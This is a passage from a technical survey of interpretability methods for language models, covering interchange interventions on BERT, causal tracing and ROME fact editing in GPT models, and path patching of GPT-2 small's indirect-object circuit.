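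The researchers therefore used what they called an interchange intervention. Take a negated pair that differs in "trees" and "elms". Elms are trees, so not having trees entails not having elms, and the right answer is "entailment". Now take a second pair that differs in "pugs" and "dogs", where the first word entails the second and *lexrel* has the opposite value. Copy the vector at the chosen location from the run on the second pair into the run on the first. If that vector holds *lexrel*, BERT's answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral". If the second pair has the same *lexrel* as the first, the answer should stay the same. In general, for any pairs *i* and *j*:

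BERT's answer to *i*, with the vector from *j* = the procedure's answer to *i*, with *lexrel* from *j*

Testing every combination of two sentence pairs takes about 7 million swaps at one location, or more than 250 million at all 36. The researchers first tried a random sample of swaps at each location, then chose the most promising location for the full test, which was in layer 3 at the word that differs in the second sentence.

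The equation did not hold for the whole dataset, so they looked for subsets within which it always held. They treated each sentence pair as a point and joined two points if swapping in both directions gave the predicted answers. If every point in a set is joined to every other, BERT behaves like the procedure on those examples. They also required some of the swaps in each set to change the answer. Without this rule, a vector that BERT never uses could pass if every example in the set had the same *lexrel*.

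Their search found separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had randomised BERT's answers, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

Within these subsets, the vector does what *lexrel* does in the procedure, which is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. But the four subsets together contain only 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset. The researchers selected them after seeing the results of the swaps, so the perfect match inside each one is partly a product of selection, and the evidence is how large the subsets are. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because it treats every swap as an independent coin toss, whereas examples that share words probably behave alike. The largest subset covered only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. Geiger and colleagues took this narrow coverage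 as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent area of meaning, but the vector could also carry something particular to those words.

The result also does not show that BERT departs from the procedure on the remaining 91%. The search was not exhaustive, so it could have missed larger subsets. The researchers fully tested only one location, and BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs. They also swapped whole vectors, but the relevant information might occupy only part of a vector.

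### Measuring a share and testing a hypothesis

Both groups performed the same operation on a network but used it to answer different questions. Vig and colleagues needed no theory of what a head computes. They chose contrasting prompts and an output measure, then calculated each component's share of the effect. A large share shows that the component carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer, but it does not identify that information.

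Geiger, Richardson and Potts had to write down a complete procedure before they could start. Every swap could then contradict that procedure, including the many swaps that should have changed nothing. A vector that flips BERT's answer whenever it is swapped in from another sentence pair, whatever the relation between the words, would have a large indirect effect, but it would fail the interchange test on every swap between examples with the same *lexrel*.

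Researchers still treat the two approaches as separate lines of work. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) groups interchange interventions with causal abstraction, and groups activation patching, path patching and causal tracing with causal mediation analysis.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave a formal account of what a successful interchange intervention proves, which the 2020 study had lacked. The account draws on a theory of how a simple causal model can describe a more detailed one. Researchers using the method propose an algorithm, match each of its variables to a location in the network, and then test the match with interchange interventions.

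A network that adds three numbers illustrates the method. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y*, stores the result at some location, and then adds *z*. To test this, researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesized algorithm is an abstraction of the network if predictions like this hold for every combination of inputs and for each of the algorithm's variables.

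Their main test used inference problems with several quantifiers and negations, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts another sentence about bakers. BERT solved 88.5% of the hardest test set, and an LSTM solved 46.3%. For each intermediate step of a logical procedure, the researchers ran a million swaps between 1,000 examples at every candidate location, then looked for the largest subset of examples on which the network and the procedure agreed. BERT matched the procedure on sizeable subsets for almost every step, while the LSTM's subsets were much smaller. Probes again found the relevant information at nearly every location, but swaps identified only a few.

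Later researchers replaced the search for subsets with a simpler score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network to score well, so that it follows a chosen algorithm. The paper also reports that adding training examples based on the same algorithm gave BERT consistently excellent accuracy on the task but very low interchange intervention accuracy, so correct answers don't show that a network follows the algorithm.

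Interchange interventions remain a standard test in this line of work, for example in *PLOT* (2026), a method for finding where a network stores a variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) repeats the argument for inserting only values the model itself produces.

The early studies assumed that a variable occupies particular neurons or a whole vector. Geiger and colleagues later introduced distributed alignment search, in which the researcher trains a reversible transformation of the activations, called an alignment map. Each test transforms the activations from both runs, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and transforms the result back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The map is usually a rotation, which lets a variable lie along any direction in the space of activations.

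If the map can adapt to fit the desired answers, we may learn little about the network from a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the IOI task, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

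Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. One direction in the model's activations separates male from female subjects, and another controls the verb. A linear map can combine the two directions. Swapping activations along the combined direction then makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

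The researchers trained such a map on Pythia-1B and obtained this false result. They also found a less artificial case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model has a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, inserting "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind had a high success rate with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when the researchers deleted the two directions that the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the map's two directions to carry, but not proof, because other components can compensate for a deletion.

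Most patching experiments swap the entire output of a head or layer without training a map, so this particular kind of false match can't arise. In their 2020 study of BERT, Geiger, Richardson and Potts didn't train a map either, but they had a different source of flexibility, because they fixed the location and then looked for examples that fitted it. Distributed alignment search instead fits the location to a fixed set of examples.

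## Causal tracing with noised subject tokens

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the sentence's subject, which hides the subject from the model, and then restores the original activations one at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. Swapping activations between two different inputs requires a second input that differs from the first in the right way, and causal tracing avoids this by damaging the first input instead.

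Vig and colleagues had patched in the opposite direction and scored the ratio of two pronouns' probabilities. Noise doesn't provide a specific wrong answer to compare with the correct one, so Meng and colleagues measured only the correct answer's probability. Noise also works for any subject, without requiring a substitute with the same number of tokens. However, noised embeddings don't correspond to any real word, and Zhang and Nanda later tested whether this changes the results.

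### Three runs on one prompt

Causal tracing is a form of denoising and uses the usual clean, corrupted and patched runs. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, the experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise to each component of the subject tokens' embeddings. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The patched run, or restored run, starts from the same noised embeddings, but the experimenter resets the residual stream to its clean value at one token and one layer.

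Writing P for the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the two effects are:

- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much damage the noise does, and the indirect effect measures how much of it one clean state repairs.

GPT models split the prompt into seven tokens, four of which ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") make up the subject. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there are 336 states to restore, each in a separate run. Meng and colleagues also repeated the procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt.

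Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, rather than three times that, reduced the model's accuracy so little that the effects of individual states were hard to make out. Two other kinds of noise, one matched to the pattern of real embeddings and one drawn from a uniform distribution, gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace.

### Early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

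Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. On average, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

States in two places had strong effects. The first was the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, which was expected because the model computes its prediction from there. The second was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points after layer 15 (counting from 0), so restoring one state out of hundreds reversed nearly half the effect of the noise.

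This early site was the new discovery. At "le", the model has processed only "The Space Needle", so its state there can't depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about the building's city, architect or height. Yet restoring that state can be enough to recover "Seattle", even though the embeddings of all four subject tokens are still noised.

Individual facts differed from the averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5%, about 11 points above the corrupted run. No single layer did as well across all facts. For some facts, an earlier subject token mattered more than the last one. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player, and part of "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

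The overall pattern also appeared in smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In the larger models, attention in the first few layers had a more visible role at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest this may be because these models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and have to gather the parts of a name more quickly.

### Restoring ten layers at once

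A residual-stream state at layer 15 contains contributions from every attention and MLP layer up to that point. To separate them, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs, and then only the attention outputs.

Restoring one MLP or attention output at a time had almost no effect, because each output is only one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, and the other terms were still computed from the noised subject. The experiments therefore restored ten consecutive layers together, from four layers before the chosen layer to five after it, and plotted the result at the chosen layer.

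At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

The window makes the location less precise. The MLP effect of 6.6 points peaked at layer 17, but it came from restoring layers 13 to 22 together. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that restoring ten layers can't show that a fact is stored in one particular layer. Comparing the 6.6 points with the 8.7-point effect also needs care, because the larger effect came from one complete residual-stream state and the smaller from ten partial contributions. Zhang and Nanda later retested the use of windows too.

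### Severing the MLPs

A clean state at the last subject token could help because it already contains the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or because it identifies the Space Needle and later layers then look up the city. The basic tracing experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because all later computation can still depend on the restored state.

Meng and colleagues designed another experiment to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of other paths. They first recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that token, as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their recorded values. The clean state could still travel along the residual stream and through attention, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at that token. Any remaining effect had to bypass those MLPs.

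Severing the MLPs removed the effect of restoring a clean state in the lowest layers, but made little difference to the effect of restoring one in higher layers. This would be expected if early states identify the subject, the middle MLPs use them to look up information about it, and later states already contain the result. Severing the attention layers instead produced no such transition.

Severing the MLPs gives stronger evidence for their role than the 6.6-point effect, because it tests whether the effect of restoring a clean state depends on them. It was also a new kind of measurement, since it blocks some of the later routes through which a component has influence, whereas ordinary patching captures influence through all of them. Path patching later generalized this into a method for studying chosen connections.

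However, the frozen MLP outputs come from a run with a noised subject and may push the model towards a wrong answer, the kind of damage Li and Janson call spoofing. Some of the lost effect could therefore come from these misleading outputs rather than from the absence of a lookup.

### From recall to storage

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT models store facts in the MLPs of the middle layers. In their account, these MLPs take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add stored properties of the subject to the residual stream, and attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

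Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so it does not directly test the claim that facts are stored in MLP weights. To test that claim, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by modifying one weight matrix in one MLP. ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, *W*, as a memory that returns a value *v* when given a key *k*. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last subject token, and the value is the MLP's output.

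To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key *k*\* over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to find a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model describes the Space Needle in general. Finally, it replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

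Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the change to other stored associations.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they compiled for the purpose. After edits at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on nearly all edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

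Edits worked best at the last subject token, where they generalised best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Edits to attention weights at layer 33 could make the model repeat that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, but the change didn't carry over to differently worded prompts. The researchers took this agreement between tracing and editing as confirmation of where and how the model stores facts.

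Their other results already gave some reason for caution. When they compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of a single MLP layer, they found that fine-tuning worked best at layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and at layer 21 in GPT-J. The best layer to edit therefore depended on both the editing method and the model.

ROME edits also worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the statement that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. *But is it really in Rome?* reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome behaved as if nothing had changed when the prompt didn't include the tower's name. The edit had changed only what the model retrieves for that name, so calling it an edit to a "fact" overstates the change.

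Researchers soon used tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, repeated the severing experiment on GPT-J. Severing the MLPs greatly reduced the effect of restored states up to about layer 8, so the group's new method, MEMIT, spread edits over a range of early-to-middle layers.

### Testing whether tracing predicts successful edits

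Meng and colleagues had found that, averaged over many facts, the layers with large tracing effects were roughly those where edits generalised best. If tracing shows where a model stores an individual fact, it should also predict where that fact is easiest to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly.

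They edited each fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time, and scored the edits by how far they raised the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (probability after edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

For the same facts and layers, they measured the tracing effect as a fraction of the damage done by the noise. They restored five MLP layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect.

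The peak effects for individual facts were spread across more layers than the averages suggested. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in GPT-J. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Part of this spread depends on the window, the set of neighbouring layers restored together. With a ten-layer window, the result plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only five layers, while the result at layer 5 comes from restoring ten, so wide windows favour layer 5 over earlier layers.

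At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But a ceiling on the scores can't fully account for the weak relationship with tracing, because Hase and colleagues also found it when they scored the edits on paraphrases. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and tracing alone explained 0.1%. Adding tracing to the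 choice of layer raised the total to 30.3%.

Inserting a false fact might also be too different from what tracing measures. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning either one layer or five. The last column below shows the most that tracing improved predictions of the rewrite score for any of the four methods.

| Editing problem | Prompt used for the edit | Aim of the edit | Extra variation explained by tracing (percentage points) |
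|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Original | Produce a chosen false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Original | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Original | Make the correct answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Original | Make the correct answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noised subject | Produce the correct answer | 3.2 |

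Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which most resembles the tracing experiment because the model has to recover the right answer from a noised subject. Fact forcing has little practical use as a form of editing, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results. Fact erasure is a more informative test, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it.

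Hase and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that most facts are spread so widely that any layer contains part of them, so they looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing did no better on these facts. The results were also similar with ten-layer windows, GPT-2 XL, and a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

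### Information flow and the choice of where to edit

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and they accept that ROME works better on average when it targets that token. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information while it processes a prompt, but editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will be most effective.

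The layers where tracing locates a fact can differ from the layers where an edit works, because each layer adds to the residual stream and an edit at one layer may override information from earlier or later ones. Hase and colleagues hypothesize: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If this is right, tracing may correctly find where a fact is stored without revealing much about where an editor could insert a new one. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers, but it doesn't explain why ROME could also insert new answers well outside them.

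Other experiments support the account of information flow without relying on edits. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) replaced the subject's representation with one from an earlier layer and found that attention then extracted the right answer up to 50% less often. The subject's representation therefore has to gain information over several layers before attention can extract the answer from it.

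In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) responded to Hase and colleagues by partly defending the use of location to guide edits. They agreed that causal tracing was a poor guide, and found that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. They suspected that methods measuring only the output tend to identify components that extract and format an answer, so editing those components leaves the underlying knowledge in place. So they looked for the MLPs that add the fact to the subject's representation. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

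They then fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing which sport the models associated with selected athletes. To test whether the old facts were gone, they retrained the edited models on half of those facts and tested them on the other half. Models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup MLPs. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one category, most choices of location worked about equally well.

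Guo and colleagues measured how well an edit lasts, while Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether it takes effect. Location may matter more for durability. Either way, Guo and colleagues' reply supports a different way of finding the right components to edit, and does not show that causal tracing can find them.

Successful edits, which Meng and colleagues used to confirm a location with ROME, can also be weak evidence for localization. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness from the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. With a simple intervention, changing these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while changing random heads usually did not. But when they optimized the intervention for each set, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five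 were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

That experiment was about attention heads and truthfulness, so it doesn't directly refute the claim about facts and MLPs. But it shows that a successful edit is weak evidence about location unless the same editing method fails elsewhere. Meng and colleagues compared layers and tokens, so their evidence is stronger than a single successful edit. However, Hase and colleagues found that ROME could insert a new answer at nearly every layer they tried.

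Recent results on causal tracing are mixed. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changed the layer that tracing picked out. It was layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". A few examples can't show how common such shifts are, but someone using tracing to choose a single layer for editing this fact would get a different layer from each prompt.

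*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, edits worked across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. Both correlations are based on layer averages, as in Meng and colleagues' work, so even 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can identify the best layer to edit for an individual fact.

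Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing and severing experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10, where the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention differed most. It also tested MEMIT edits on eight candidate ranges of layers, using the same 1,000 facts for each.

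## Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a component measures how much its output matters to the prediction, but doesn't identify which later components use that output. All later components read from the same residual stream, so the patch changes the input to every one of them.

In an invented example, component A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and component B copies A's output. One model computes its score as 4 × A and ignores B, while another computes A + 3 × B. Patching A lowers the score from 4 to 0 in both models. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change A while holding B at 1, which gives a score of 0 in the first model and 3 in the second. A's direct effect and its effect through B can also cancel out. If the score were 3 × A − 3 × B, patching A would not change the score, even though the model uses both components.

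Meng and colleagues had handled one case of this problem by severing the MLPs at the last subject token. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching, a more general method that measures the influence of one chosen component on another. They used it to study how GPT-2 small does the IOI task and proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

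### The prompts and the score

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (IO). John, the subject, appears twice, at positions the researchers call S1 and S2. The model predicts the next word from the last token, labeled END. This procedure gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, each one token long. They made a corrupted version of each prompt by putting three unrelated names into the same template, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". These ABC prompts have the same grammar, and a name should still come next, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. Their activations therefore lack the information needed for the task but keep most of the other information.

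The researchers also used ABC prompts to calculate the averages for mean ablation, which they preferred because zero ablation gave noisy results. At first they averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, and ablating the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to do little. Their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, explains that this average removed information about which name was repeated but kept the information that a name was repeated. Averages over ABC prompts contain neither. The researchers averaged each template separately, because a position that holds a name in one template may hold a verb in another.

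"Interpretability in the Wild" used the logit difference as its score, which is the logit for the indirect object's name minus the logit for the subject's name. A component that makes names in general more likely raises both logits and leaves the difference unchanged, so the score measures the model's preference between the two names, not how likely it is to produce either. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, but gave it an average probability of only 49%.

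### The four passes

An attention head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at every position it can read from. The dot product of the query with each key determines how much weight that position gets, and the head's output is built from the weighted sum of the values. An earlier component can therefore influence the head through the query, keys or values, and path patching can test each route separately.

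Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, both counted from 0) influences the query of head 9.9 at END. Head 7.9 is the sender, and the query is the receiver.

1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store the output of 7.9.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, replacing the output of 7.9 with its ABC value and freezing every other head at its stored output. Let the model recompute the MLPs and the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before a component reads it. Save the query that 9.9 computes at END.
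4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the saved one. Everything after it runs normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

The third pass matters most because head 7.9 could also affect 9.9 through a head in layer 8, such as 8.6, and freezing 8.6 blocks that route. In the fourth pass, 7.9 has its normal output again, so any change in the answer must come from the query of 9.9. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

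To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the experimenter makes the final residual stream the receiver. The direct effect here excludes routes through other attention heads but includes routes through MLPs, which the third pass recomputes. To exclude the MLP routes, the experimenter has to freeze the MLPs too.

Methods called "path patching" do not always freeze the same components. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "total-effect" version that lets the other components change. This version's scores include influence that reaches the receiver through intermediate components, so a high score does not establish direct communication between two heads, as the paper notes.

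### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues began by measuring every head's direct effect on the logits at END. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 with their ABC values greatly reduced the logit difference. Replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, so these two heads normally shift the logits away from the right answer.

The three helpful heads mostly attended to the IO name, with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result directly into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, and the researchers called these heads Name Movers. The two opposing heads, the Negative Name Movers,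 passed the same test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

The researchers then investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They used path patching to the Name Movers' queries and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These heads normally suppress attention to the subject, so the researchers named them S-Inhibition heads.

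These heads could identify the subject by its name or by its position. The researchers tested both possibilities by patching in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same.

| Name signal | Logit difference with original position signal | Logit difference with reversed position signal |
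|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*n* fits these logit differences fairly well. Here *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and *n* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore had more than twice the effect of the name signal. Lengthening the start of the altered sentences left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57), which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position.

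The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the first one has to reach that position in an earlier layer. Path patching to these heads' values found two kinds of head that bring it there. Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", "went". Earlier research had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "John went" has already appeared, they make "went" more likely after the next "John". In the IOI circuit, their output seems to point to the first "John" instead. The induction heads depend on Previous Token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

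| Class | Heads | Role in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect the repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeated name through the word after it |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
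| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Reduce the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly when the Name Movers are disabled |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. The Name Movers passed a direct test of copying, but Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for similar checks of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of these later MLPs at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the task depends on them in some way the circuit doesn't describe.

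The researchers found the Backup Name Movers when they ablated all three Name Movers to check for other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now had large direct effects. They added eight of these to the circuit, based on a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled Name Movers. McGrath and colleagues later studied this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*.

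Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the analysis in *MURANO*, a software framework for such experiments. The same three heads had the strongest positive influence on the answer, and the same two had the strongest negative influence. But ablating the Name Movers slightly improved the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. Path patching and ablation give different results here because the Name Movers write the answer in the intact model, but the model can produce it without them.

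Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched from the S-Inhibition heads to each Name Mover's query separately. Patching closed 28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores for head 9.9 and 22.8% for head 10.0. For head 9.6, it raised the logit difference by 4.9% of the gap, so the proposed mechanism held for two of the three Name Movers.

### The circuit in other models

Wang and colleagues found in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium that some heads with a direct effect on the logits did not attend to either name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, then analysed this model in full and found all the components of the original circuit. One difference was that GPT-2 medium's single Negative Name Mover attended only to the second occurrence of the subject, whereas such heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names.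 It also had a larger effect than any other head in GPT-2 medium.

They also applied path patching to a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The circuit for this task shared 25 of its 32 most important heads with the IOI circuit, but its inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours and didn't help. When the researchers intervened on four heads to make the circuit behave as it does in the IOI task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good evidence for the inhibition mechanism, because they used it to predict the effect of a change on a different task.

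Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, found a similar circuit in CPM, a model trained only on Chinese. It had no Negative Name Movers but did have a head that lowered the logit of the repeated name. They caution that the design of the prompt pairs strongly affects which circuit path patching finds. Their IOI experiments followed the original templates, so the agreement between models may not extend to other types of sentence.

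### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A list of heads with plausible roles may still leave out much of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the circuit as a whole. Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average logit difference, and *F*(*C*) the value after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit *C*. *C*∖*K* is the circuit without a set of heads *K*, and *M*∖*K* is the model without them. The researchers set three criteria:

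- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small, meaning that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every set *K* in the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model respond similarly to the same damage.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large, meaning that *v* makes a difference at least once the heads in *K* are gone.

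The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Later studies found that the 87% figure depends on how the ablation is done.

A simpler circuit, with 13 of the 26 heads and no Negative or Backup Name Movers, did better on this criterion, with a gap of only 0.1. One likely reason is that its omissions offset each other. Removing the two Negative Name Movers from the larger circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, well above the full model's, while leaving out Backup Name Movers lowers the logit difference.

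The completeness criterion should catch such omissions. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them to work. A circuit containing just one would be perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model would disable the circuit and leave the model working.

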